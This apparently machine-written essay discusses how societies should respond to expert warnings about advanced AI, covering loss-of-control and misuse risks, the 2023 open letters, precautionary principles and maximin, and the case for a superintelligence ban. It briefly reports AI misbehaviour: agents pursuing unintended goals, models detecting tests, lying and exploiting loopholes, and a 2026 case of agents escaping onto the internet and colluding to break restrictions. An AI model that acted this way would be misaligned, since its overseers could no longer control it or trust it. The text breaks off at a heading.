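# How societies should respond to expert warnings about advanced AI before the risk is settled

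## The warnings and the choice they present

Advanced AI means today's most generally capable AI systems and any more capable ones built later. Several of the field's founding scientists and the heads of some of its largest companies have warned that such systems could cause a catastrophe. Other researchers of similar standing think the danger is remote or that the warnings describe it badly. The most serious risks under discussion are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Development continues while the experts disagree, so governments and voters are choosing a response even if they don't mean to.

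### What the warnings describe

The warnings cover three different dangers. One is loss of human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, defines this as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For that to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine control, which includes deceiving overseers, carrying out long plans and resisting shutdown. They would also need a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to give them access to important infrastructure, such as power grids or financial systems.

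The tendency can arise without anyone intending harm. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal its makers never intended, which went unnoticed in training because the agent performed well.

Catastrophic misuse requires only a person with bad intentions and a capable tool. The main concerns are cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. It is hard to tell how far practical obstacles would still stop the novice.

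Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on people. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work, for example, has much more reason to keep them represented than one funded by taxes on AI profits. If firms and public bodies replace people step by step, each under pressure from the others, people could gradually lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes such scenarios and points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption is fair to question, since a society whose institutions were failing might also struggle to keep its chip factories running.

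Nobody can yet make a defensible numerical estimate of these dangers, because there are no past cases to count and the systems that might cause such catastrophes mostly do not exist. Tests before release do not reliably predict how today's systems will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice. Reviewing evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the AI systems of that time could not cause a loss of control, and that nobody could reliably determine whether the early signs would develop into one. Such judgements go out of date quickly, and by July 2026 the 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) were warning that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research.

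The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) write in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that most experts who speak of an existential threat say its probability is unclear and therefore impossible to dismiss, not that the threat is probable. The scholars add that people generally agree the risk is above zero. That is probably right but of little use, since the same holds for almost any disaster one can describe.

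### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Risk" in ordinary speech covers three states of knowledge that call for different handling. In the strict sense, a person faces risk when they know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A car insurer, for example, doesn't know which customers will crash next year, but it can estimate fairly closely how many will from the records of past drivers.

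Under uncertainty, a person can name the possible outcomes but has no sound basis for assigning them probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Someone going on a first date knows it might lead to a marriage, a friendship or an awkward hour, but cannot say how likely each is. Under ignorance, a person cannot even name all the possible outcomes. For example, a couple who buy an old house might find a disused well under the kitchen floor, a possibility they had never considered.

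AI presents risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Scams that use AI-generated voices or text are common enough that, with better records, someone could estimate their probability as an insurer does for crashes. Loss of control falls mostly under uncertainty. Some effects of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, presumably fall under ignorance.

The distinction matters because the standard way to weigh a gamble is to calculate its expected value, by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. People often guess the missing probabilities, but with stakes this large the result depends almost entirely on the guess. Suppose a catastrophe would kill eight billion people. A policy that lowers its probability by one in a hundred saves 80 million lives in expectation, while one that lowers it by one in a hundred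 million saves 80. For most proposed policies, nobody can show which figure is closer to the truth.

### From Turing to the letters of 2023

Worries about controlling AI are about as old as the computer. Bengio and colleagues trace them to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. In 1965, Good made the especially influential argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and could start a series of improvements that left human intelligence far behind. The idea had a small audience for decades, then suddenly gained a large one in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

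That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the letter did not call for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market.

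The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures. Early signers included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the *International AI Safety Report*. According to IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI*, the first 1,200 or so signers included a few people from Google, DeepMind and Microsoft but nobody from OpenAI.

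The refusals are at least as informative, because people refused for opposite reasons. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, rejected the letter's premise. He and Andrew Ng, who had helped to launch the Google Brain research group, argued that a pause was premature. ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023) listed Bill Gates as another opponent. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind objected that only the signers would have stopped, and that nobody could have monitored them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, wrote in TIME that he had declined to sign because the letter asked for too little, though six months was better than nothing.

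The letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models, whose four authors publicly rejected the letter's whole framing. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted regulators to make developers disclose their training data and model designs. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, also objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4".

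No pause followed. Musk told a conference in June that he had never expected one and had only wanted his view on the record (Fortune, 2023).

By then the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, had released a second text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, on May 30. Its single sentence of 22 words says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it at its release, according to Goudarzi (2023). Altman and Hassabis signed this time, as did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Bengio signed too, as did Gates, who had opposed the pause weeks earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, also signed. He had kept quiet in March because he did not want to criticise any company while Google still employed him, according to Meyer (2023), but he had since resigned.

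Musk, Wozniak and LeCun did not sign, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed either. Emily Bender, one of the four critics of the March letter, dismissed the new statement as a worry about "Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

People who had disagreed in March could agree in May mostly because the sentence committed them to so little. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that people might have objected to the details of a longer text. Meyer was more critical, arguing that the wording flattered the technology while leaving company heads free to do as they liked. One signer told Fast Company that the sentence "sounds true" even to somebody who thinks the problem is more or less under control.

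Some critics called the warnings a sales technique. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quoted the columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that talk of apocalypse served Altman's marketing strategy, and the writer Alex Kantrowitz, who suspected that executives were asking for regulation so they could help write it. Such motives may explain why some executives signed, but they don't explain Hinton's signature well, since he had just left a job at one of the companies to speak freely. A warning can also be true even if the person giving it has something to gain.

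The two texts together show that the field, or a large part of it, agreed the danger deserved priority but could not agree on any response.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Part of the difficulty is timing, a problem older than AI. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Hardly anyone in 1900 could have predicted that cars would bring smog and sprawling suburbs, and by the time everyone could see these effects, people had built whole cities around driving.

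Bengio and colleagues call a version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may impose useless or harmful measures if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for strong evidence. AI makes the dilemma harder, partly because nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once a developer publishes them.

Collingridge's own remedy was to keep technologies flexible, introduce them in small steps and learn from mistakes while they do little damage. That is good advice for most technologies, but it works only if people survive their mistakes and can correct them, and the gravest warnings about AI are that they may not get that chance.

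### The possible responses

Governments have more choices than "ban it" and "leave it alone". From mildest to strongest, the main ones are these:

1. Research: governments and companies pay for work on measuring and reducing the dangers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, includes the assessment of loss-of-control risk in its agenda.
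2. Monitoring: officials keep track of the most capable systems, of large concentrations of computing power, and of accidents and misuse.
3. Disclosure: developers have to publish what they know. Laws in California and New York oblige developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and disclose their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to TechTarget's *AI existential risk*.
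4. Testing before release: developers or outside auditors check a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it.
5. Limits on pace: developers keep going, but more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for this, and in September 2026 Amodei called for an actual slowdown, with support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis, as Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported.
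6. A ban: governments forbid certain systems altogether. More than 134,000 people have signed a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely, and strong public support.

A government can combine these measures, and the signers of the 2023 pause letter asked for most of them at once. The order is also only approximate. A testing rule that no developer can satisfy amounts to a ban, and an unenforced ban may achieve less than decent monitoring. Bengio and colleagues add resilience, which means strengthening infrastructure and institutions so that they can absorb harm and recover, and which can accompany any of the six. Research, monitoring and disclosure mainly provide information. Mandatory testing, limits on pace and bans can also hold back useful products,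 and most of the disagreement is about them.

### Who should decide what

Choosing among these responses requires knowledge of AI and a judgement about how much danger is worth accepting for which benefits. Experts have special authority only on the first. They have a duty to explain what could happen, how confident they are and why, and to declare any money they stand to make. Bengio and colleagues deliberately keep to that role and recommend no specific policies. A scientist who signs an open letter calling for a six-month pause is making a political judgement, as any citizen may, but readers will tend to give it a scientist's authority.

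Citizens should judge how much danger to accept, since they will live with the result. The signers of the pause letter wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Gebru and colleagues, who sharply criticized the letter, endorsed that line but added that academics who depend on the industry's money should not decide either, and that the people AI affects most, including gig workers, artists and immigrants, should have a say.

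Officials have the power to compel, and they have to make decisions before the debate is settled, give their reasons, and change course when the evidence changes. Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to act on incomplete evidence, because they must protect the right to life even against threats that science has not confirmed. Such a duty would require a government to do something, but it would not determine which of the six responses to choose.

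### Four positions

Those who would stop believe nobody should build more powerful systems until developers can show that those systems are safe. Those who would slow down want development to continue at a pace that safety work can match, with stricter rules as signs of danger appear. Those who would wait want governments to act on demonstrated harms and leave speculative ones alone. Those who would hurry point out that delay also harms people, such as patients who die before the discovery of a treatment that AI could have helped find.

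The underlying dispute is over whether the burden of proof falls on those who call AI dangerous or those who call it safe. The four camps also differ on how far outsiders should trust a field whose members give widely different estimates in surveys, and on whether earlier expert alarms came true often enough to justify heeding this one. They disagree about what the public wants, how far its wishes should bind a government, and whether a country that restrains its own developers achieves anything if its rivals carry on.

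## How precautionary principles work and where they fail

A precautionary principle permits or requires protective action against a serious threat before anyone has proved that the threat exists or how large it is. People who want AI developers to show that their systems are safe, instead of leaving critics to show that they are dangerous, are relying on some form of this principle. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) traces the idea to West Germany in the 1970s, when planners faced acid rain and a polluted North Sea. It appealed partly because regulators had a record of acting too late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time scientists had established that it caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

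### Weak and strong versions

More than twenty definitions of the principle exist, but most have the same three parts, which the philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls the "tripod". They are a threat of some severity, a minimum of evidence, and a response. Put together, they make a sentence with blanks in it: if there is at least this much evidence of a threat at least this bad, take this action. Here is how three versions fill in the blanks:

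| Version | Threat | Evidence | Response | Who must prove their case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use the missing certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Not mentioned |
| Wingspread statement (1998) | Any harm to human health or the environment | Incomplete knowledge of cause and effect | Take precautionary measures | Those who propose the activity |
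| Blackwelder (2002) | Significant damage to health or the environment | Uncertainty about the damage or its likelihood | Prevent the activity until science shows that the damage will not occur | Those who propose the activity |

The Rio Declaration, which came out of a United Nations conference, is the standard example of a weak precautionary principle. A government that applied it to AI could still decline to regulate because a measure cost too much, but not merely because experts disagree. The Wingspread statement, drawn up by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, is much stronger. Any threat of harm triggers it, it doesn't mention cost, and the developer of a new model would bear the burden of proof. Blackwelder's wording is stronger still because it requires certainty that no damage will occur, which Kaivanto points out is more than even a criminal court requires.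 No company could provide that certainty for a chatbot, let alone for a superintelligence.

Some people insist on something close to certainty before taking precautions, although critics call the weak versions of the principle trivial because they think no reasonable person would insist on certainty. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, by the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), replies to prominent writers who hold that policymakers should ignore catastrophic AI risks because those risks are so uncertain. That position is incompatible with even the Rio wording. Steel adds that a weak version rules out any decision method that can't work without probabilities, such as ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

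Except in extreme wordings like Blackwelder's, strong versions of the precautionary principle require a developer to show that a product is safe to some agreed standard, as a drug company does. Most of the argument is about where to set that standard. The complaint that a developer could never prove a product absolutely safe applies only to the extreme wordings. Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about the risks. A company has a reason to study its product if it must show the product is safe, but may prefer not to look if it can keep selling until someone else proves harm.

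How much evidence a society should require before acting on a warning depends on whether it would be worse to act against a danger that isn't real or to fail to act against one that is. Scientists usually guard against false alarms, because a false finding can mislead other researchers for years. A regulator may reasonably accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real dangers, like a computer owner who would rather have a virus scanner that flags a few harmless programs than one that lets a malicious program through.

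Kaivanto formally compares the expected loss from wrongly stopping a technology with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. If the loss from a mistaken ban is much smaller, the regulator should stop the technology, and if it is much larger, the regulator should allow it. In between, the best policy is a limited, closely monitored trial. That middle range exists only if the available science can distinguish harmful technologies from harmless ones to some degree. If it can't, or if the public no longer trusts it, the middle range disappears, and people who disagree about the losses end up demanding either a ban or no restrictions. The AI debate partly resembles this situation.

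### Break-even analysis

Calculating expected costs requires probabilities, and nobody has reliable ones for the gravest AI risks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes a method that sometimes works without them. Suppose a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth having because even the lowest benefit in that range exceeds the cost. By the same reasoning, if fracking or some use of AI has costs of $500 million and benefits between $600 million and $500 billion, banning it would be a mistake.

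The method stops working when the ranges overlap. Sunstein imagines a technology whose costs could range from zero to $900 billion, or be as bad as human extinction, and whose benefits could range from zero to $900 billion, or even $2 trillion. Advanced AI as a whole looks like this, and so do most safety rules for it, though less obviously. If the danger a rule guards against turns out to be imaginary, the rule has no benefit, so its range of benefits starts at zero. The exceptions are rules that also do some ordinary good. Better security around a model's weights, for example, protects a company from thieves whether or not AI ever threatens anyone's life.

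When the probabilities are unknown, one could treat every outcome as equally likely. Sunstein considers this arbitrary. The estimated chance of catastrophe would depend on how someone divides up the future. It would be 50% if the outcomes were "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 33% if they were catastrophe, stagnation and prosperity, even though the person had learned nothing new about AI.

### Maximin and its conditions

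Where break-even analysis fails, some philosophers turn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. If you choose A, either you receive $100 or someone shoots you. If you choose B, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. You know nothing about the odds. Maximin favours B because being slapped is less bad than being shot, and most people would presumably agree. They might change their minds if they learned that the chance of being shot was one in ten million and that B nearly always ended in the slap.

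As a rule for every occasion, maximin is much too timid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the 7-or-6 option, which means giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The political philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it made most sense in situations with three features:

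- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The person choosing cares very little, if at all, for gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threatened outcomes must be realistic, so that the principle doesn't require people to prepare for every imaginable disaster.

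Advanced AI fits the condition about missing probabilities fairly well. Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer. He also thinks that complete uncertainty is rare and that people can often give at least a range, such as above 1% and below 5%. A narrower range weakens the case for maximin. This creates some difficulty for Tokson's argument. He considers AI a prime candidate for maximin but also argues that experts can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of its components: that someone builds a supercapable system, that its goals conflict with human ones, and that humans, so outmatched, die out. If those estimates are any good, a government can use them to calculate expected value and has less need for maximin.

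However, precaution can still be justified when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends it by arguing that people may give more weight to bad scenarios even when they know exactly how likely those are. Homeowners do this when they buy fire insurance, even though the premiums exceed the average loss.

Tokson's components are more helpful in showing that the threat is realistic. AI systems already outperform people in many narrow domains, and some have pursued goals that their makers did not intend. Humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. These facts suggest that the scenario is more than pure invention, though they do not show that human extinction is likely. The requirement that a threat be realistic is slightly awkward, as Sunstein notes, because calling an outcome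 unrealistic already assigns it a probability near zero.

Extinction is surely an outcome one can hardly accept. But on Steel's reading of Gardiner, the precaution must also guarantee that the catastrophe will not happen. Few proposals for AI could offer that guarantee, and a six-month pause certainly could not.

AI fits the condition about gains least well. Gardiner's example works because an extra $50 isn't worth risking a bullet. If A offered a cure for your child's fatal illness instead of $100, maximin would still favour B, but many parents would choose A. Gardiner thought that climate policy met this condition because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. Sunstein doubts even that, and he expects that removing AI's worst cases would also remove extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. People who are ill now have particular reason to care about those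 gains.

A defender of maximin can answer that "caring little" about gains is relative, and that any gain is small compared with extinction because some outcomes are so bad that no benefit can make up for them. But the defender is then assuming that large benefits can't justify a risk of extinction of unknown size, which is the question in dispute.

The condition is easier to assess for particular measures than for AI in general. Testing new models for their ability to help someone make a biological weapon sacrifices very little, so it roughly meets the condition. A permanent ban on more capable systems would sacrifice a great deal, and a delay of a few years would fall somewhere in between. Gardiner's version therefore gives much stronger support to precautions that sacrifice little than to those that sacrifice a lot. Steel regards this as its main weakness, because almost any sensible rule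 leads to the same choice when a precaution sacrifices almost nothing and is sure to work.

### What maximin would cost

Sunstein himself objects to applying maximin outside those easy cases, partly because of the expense. A society might face a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many hazards that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it followed maximin, it would spend heavily on the possible catastrophes, and after paying to address the first one it might have nothing left for the likely hazards. Maximin might also keep everybody at home indefinitely, since that would reduce the worst case of the next pandemic.

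Maximin can also deprive people of what Sunstein calls "miracles", because it considers only worst cases. It treats a technology that might end hunger the same as one that might produce a nicer shade of paint if their worst cases are equally bad. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for his principle, and the philosopher Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date. Aggressive regulation of modified crops might have kept cheap nutrition from very poor people.

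Precautions also create uncertain risks. A ban on advanced AI might push the work into secret military programmes, or leave doctors without a tool they need in the next pandemic. Nobody can assign probabilities to these outcomes either, so a person using maximin has to compare the worst case of the ban with the worst case of the technology. That comparison may still favour the ban, but this is no longer obvious.

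Some economists prefer a rule called minimax regret, which takes lost benefits into account. For each option, one works out the most it could fall short of the best available choice, then picks the option for which that shortfall is smallest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a dying lake to show how this differs from maximin. Adding an iron compound might save the lake, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and in every case it would harm the animals that drink there. If the lake's death counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as 5, the worst result is a loss of 17 with iron and 12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. But doing nothing could turn out 7 worse than adding iron, if the iron would have worked, while adding iron could turn out at most 5 worse than doing nothing. Minimax regret therefore favours the iron. Both rules have defenders who call them precautionary.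 Switching between them changes less for AI than for the lake, because the regret of having caused an extinction would exceed almost any other.

Sunstein still thinks maximin is sometimes justified. He wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. It would be silly to ban a new technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst cost $10 million. But if the worst case is catastrophic and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, for AI as for pandemics, and accepts that they may prove excessive.

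### Whether strong precaution forbids everything

Sunstein's best-known objection to strong precaution is that, taken literally, it forbids governments both to act and to refrain from acting. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, he takes the strong principle to require regulation of anything that might endanger health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. But regulation carries possible risks too. Applied to advanced AI, the principle would forbid allowing the technology, because it might lead to a disaster, and would also forbid banning it, because a ban might delay a vaccine.

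Steel shows that ignoring risks that lack a minimum of evidence does not remove the contradiction, because the evidence for a precaution's own harms can reach the same minimum. Saying that a precaution is only against one particular danger does not remove it either. A surgeon who gives antibiotics to prevent an infection still has to consider that their overuse breeds resistant bacteria.

Steel's solution is to require proportionality, which roughly means that the response should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He divides this into two tests, consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that supports it does not also count against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test. In practice, a government would choose a safety target and then look for the least demanding standard of evidence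 that did not lead to a contradiction.

Suppose a government aims to avoid any catastrophe that kills a billion people. If a mere possibility counts as enough evidence, a ban on advanced AI fails the consistency test, because it could also lead to such a catastrophe, such as a pandemic that AI would have stopped. So the government raises the standard and requires a plausible mechanism supported by some observations. Compulsory testing now passes, because researchers have watched AI systems learn goals nobody intended, and there is no comparable evidence that testing models would kill a billion people. Whether a worldwide ban passes depends on how strong the evidence is that people will need advanced AI to survive some other threat. If testing and a ban both pass, and both would prevent such a catastrophe, efficiency favours testing.

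This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis, provided the government defines the harm in general terms. If it defines the harm as "catastrophe caused by AI", no restriction on AI can fail the consistency test, because the definition leaves out people harmed by the restriction. With a fair definition, the dispute is about whether the evidence for the harms of delay is as strong as the evidence for the harms of haste. In the historical cases that defenders of precaution cite, the evidence was usually stronger on one side.

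### Very small probabilities

If a catastrophe is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it can outweigh everything else. Suppose a government values each of eight billion lives at $10 million. A measure that costs $1 billion then pays for itself if it lowers the probability of extinction by one in 80 million. Nobody can distinguish a reduction that small from no reduction at all, so an advocate could justify almost any expense.

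The problem is worse for rules that give catastrophe absolute priority. Some philosophers, including Steel, have proposed choosing whichever option has the lowest probability of catastrophe and considering other consequences only to break ties. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, applies this rule to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. Before its first run in 2008, a few critics feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. CERN's safety review found no danger, and Stefánsson thinks the laboratory was right to go ahead. But CERN could not have been certain, and the proposed rule would have forbidden the experiment if even the slightest doubt remained, whatever the benefits.

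A natural reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, which lawyers call *de minimis*. Stefánsson objects that a sharp threshold gives absurd importance to tiny changes. If the estimated risk were just below the threshold, one more dissenting professor could push it above, and then no benefit could justify the experiment. A vague threshold causes a different problem. Suppose God offers a government a series of deals, each with a slightly higher national income and a slightly higher chance of extinction than the one before. Each step seems worth taking, yet the last deal is plainly worse than no deal.

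These defects in the theory are real, but they matter less in practice. A speed limit is also an arbitrary cutoff, and drivers can still follow it. A regulator can require scientific reasons for taking a threat seriously, such as a known mechanism or a precedent, without claiming to know the threat's exact probability. The risk from AI is harder to dismiss than the risk from the collider, because CERN could point out that nature had already produced such collisions many times without destroying the Earth, and nobody can point to a similar record for superintelligence.

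The objection also applies to people who want to develop AI faster. If a one-in-80-million chance of catastrophe could justify any restriction, then a one-in-80-million chance that AI will save humanity from extinction could justify any amount of haste. Both sides should have to meet the same minimum standard of evidence.

### Small risks that add up

Thresholds cause another problem when a danger builds up in small steps. The philosopher Johanna Thoma raised this problem for precautionary principles in general in *Time for caution* (2022), and Kate Vredenburgh has applied it to AI. A regulator must first decide whether to apply a precautionary principle to one model, a year's worth of models or the whole course of AI development. If it judges one model at a time, a model slightly more capable than the last adds very little risk and brings real benefits, so the regulator approves it, and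 then approves the next for the same reason. Together, the models may create a danger that the regulator would never have approved.

Suppose each release has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, and the regulator refuses any release with a risk above 1%. Every release is approved, but the chance that at least one of 100 releases causes a catastrophe is about 9.5% (1 − 0.999^100). The total risk first exceeds 1% at the eleventh release, although that release is no more dangerous than the tenth. If five companies make twenty releases each, every company can truthfully say that its own releases carry a total risk of only about 2%.

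The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If the 0.1% reflects doubt about a single fact that applies to every model, such as whether a certain training method is sound, then 100 releases may be hardly riskier than one. For AI, the risks are probably partly independent. The risk per release is also unlikely to stay constant as models grow more capable.

People tend to ignore risks they have already survived, which makes the problem worse. After fifty uneventful releases, a regulator may reason that the past danger is over and that the next model adds only a 0.1% risk. That is correct, but it was equally correct before the first release, so a regulator who reasons this way will never stop approving models. Thoma concludes that a precautionary principle can work only if it governs a series of decisions over time. Even then, a vague threshold makes it tempting to allow one more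 release.

In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves under fairly mild assumptions that a rule with a risk threshold can approve every part of a plan but reject the plan as a whole. To avoid this, a regulator would have to jointly evaluate every policy and product it will ever consider, which is impossible.

The severity of the harm can build up in the same way as its probability. Vredenburgh compares AI to banking before the financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. Each step looked harmless, and the system kept absorbing shocks until reserves fell too low. Societies that hand over more and more of their work to AI systems could become fragile in a similar way, even if no single system is dangerous.

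A regulator could respond by setting a limit on total risk over, say, ten years and counting each release's risk against it. A single body would then have to track every company's releases and estimate the risk of each, and at present those estimates would be little more than guesses. Vredenburgh suggests monitoring the system as a whole, much as central banks run stress tests to see whether banks would survive a shock. Researchers have yet to develop equivalent tests for a society's dependence on AI. Either approach requires politicians to think in decades, and Vredenburgh doubts that they will, citing their record on climate change.

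## The case for stopping until safety is shown

A government can avoid approving a dangerous series of small steps by refusing the whole series until somebody shows that it ends safely. Advocates of stopping want this rule for superintelligence, with the burden of proof on its developers. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) quotes a version of the rule by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Under this version, companies could keep making narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. They could build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only if they "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they can control those systems.

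The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, similarly calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that would end only once there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Unlike the pause in the 2023 letter, the prohibition has no stated length, and a lack of public support could keep it in force even if every scientist were satisfied.

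People can sign the statement whether they expect researchers to solve the safety problem in five years or never, which may help to explain why the signatories are so varied. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Hinton alongside Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Bengio, Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson also signed, according to Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation.

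### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

The starkest case for a prohibition is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had found the 2023 letter too weak. They argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, take this thesis as their starting point. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and their own reasoning runs roughly like this:

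1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence and could succeed soon, especially if AI systems take over AI research.
2. Developers cannot choose such a system's goals. They don't write its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably read from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation.
3. AI systems are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks, so a wrong goal does more damage.
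4. A superintelligence whose goals leave out human survival would plausibly cause extinction, either on purpose, to stop people from building a rival, or as a side effect of something else it wanted.
5. People would not get a second attempt, because the hardest problems appear only in systems too powerful to correct.

The claim about speed looks stronger now than when they made it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had found for March 2024 to October 2025. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

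There is also good evidence that developers can't reliably make a model behave as they intend. Scher and colleagues point out that models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. In a case that came to light in July 2026, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The agents worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

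The weakest step in the argument is the inference that because developers cannot choose a system's goals, those goals will leave out human survival. A system that learned from human writing and human approval might end up with goals that are flawed but tolerable, as most people's are. The misbehaviour of today's models shows that training is unreliable, but it is much weaker evidence that a far more capable system would want something incompatible with human life.

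Scher and colleagues' case requires less certainty than the book's. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. If 10% is about right, expected value alone justifies very expensive precautions, without any appeal to maximin. But the figure comes from surveys and public remarks by researchers, so the argument depends on how good their judgement is.

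### Four ways to survive

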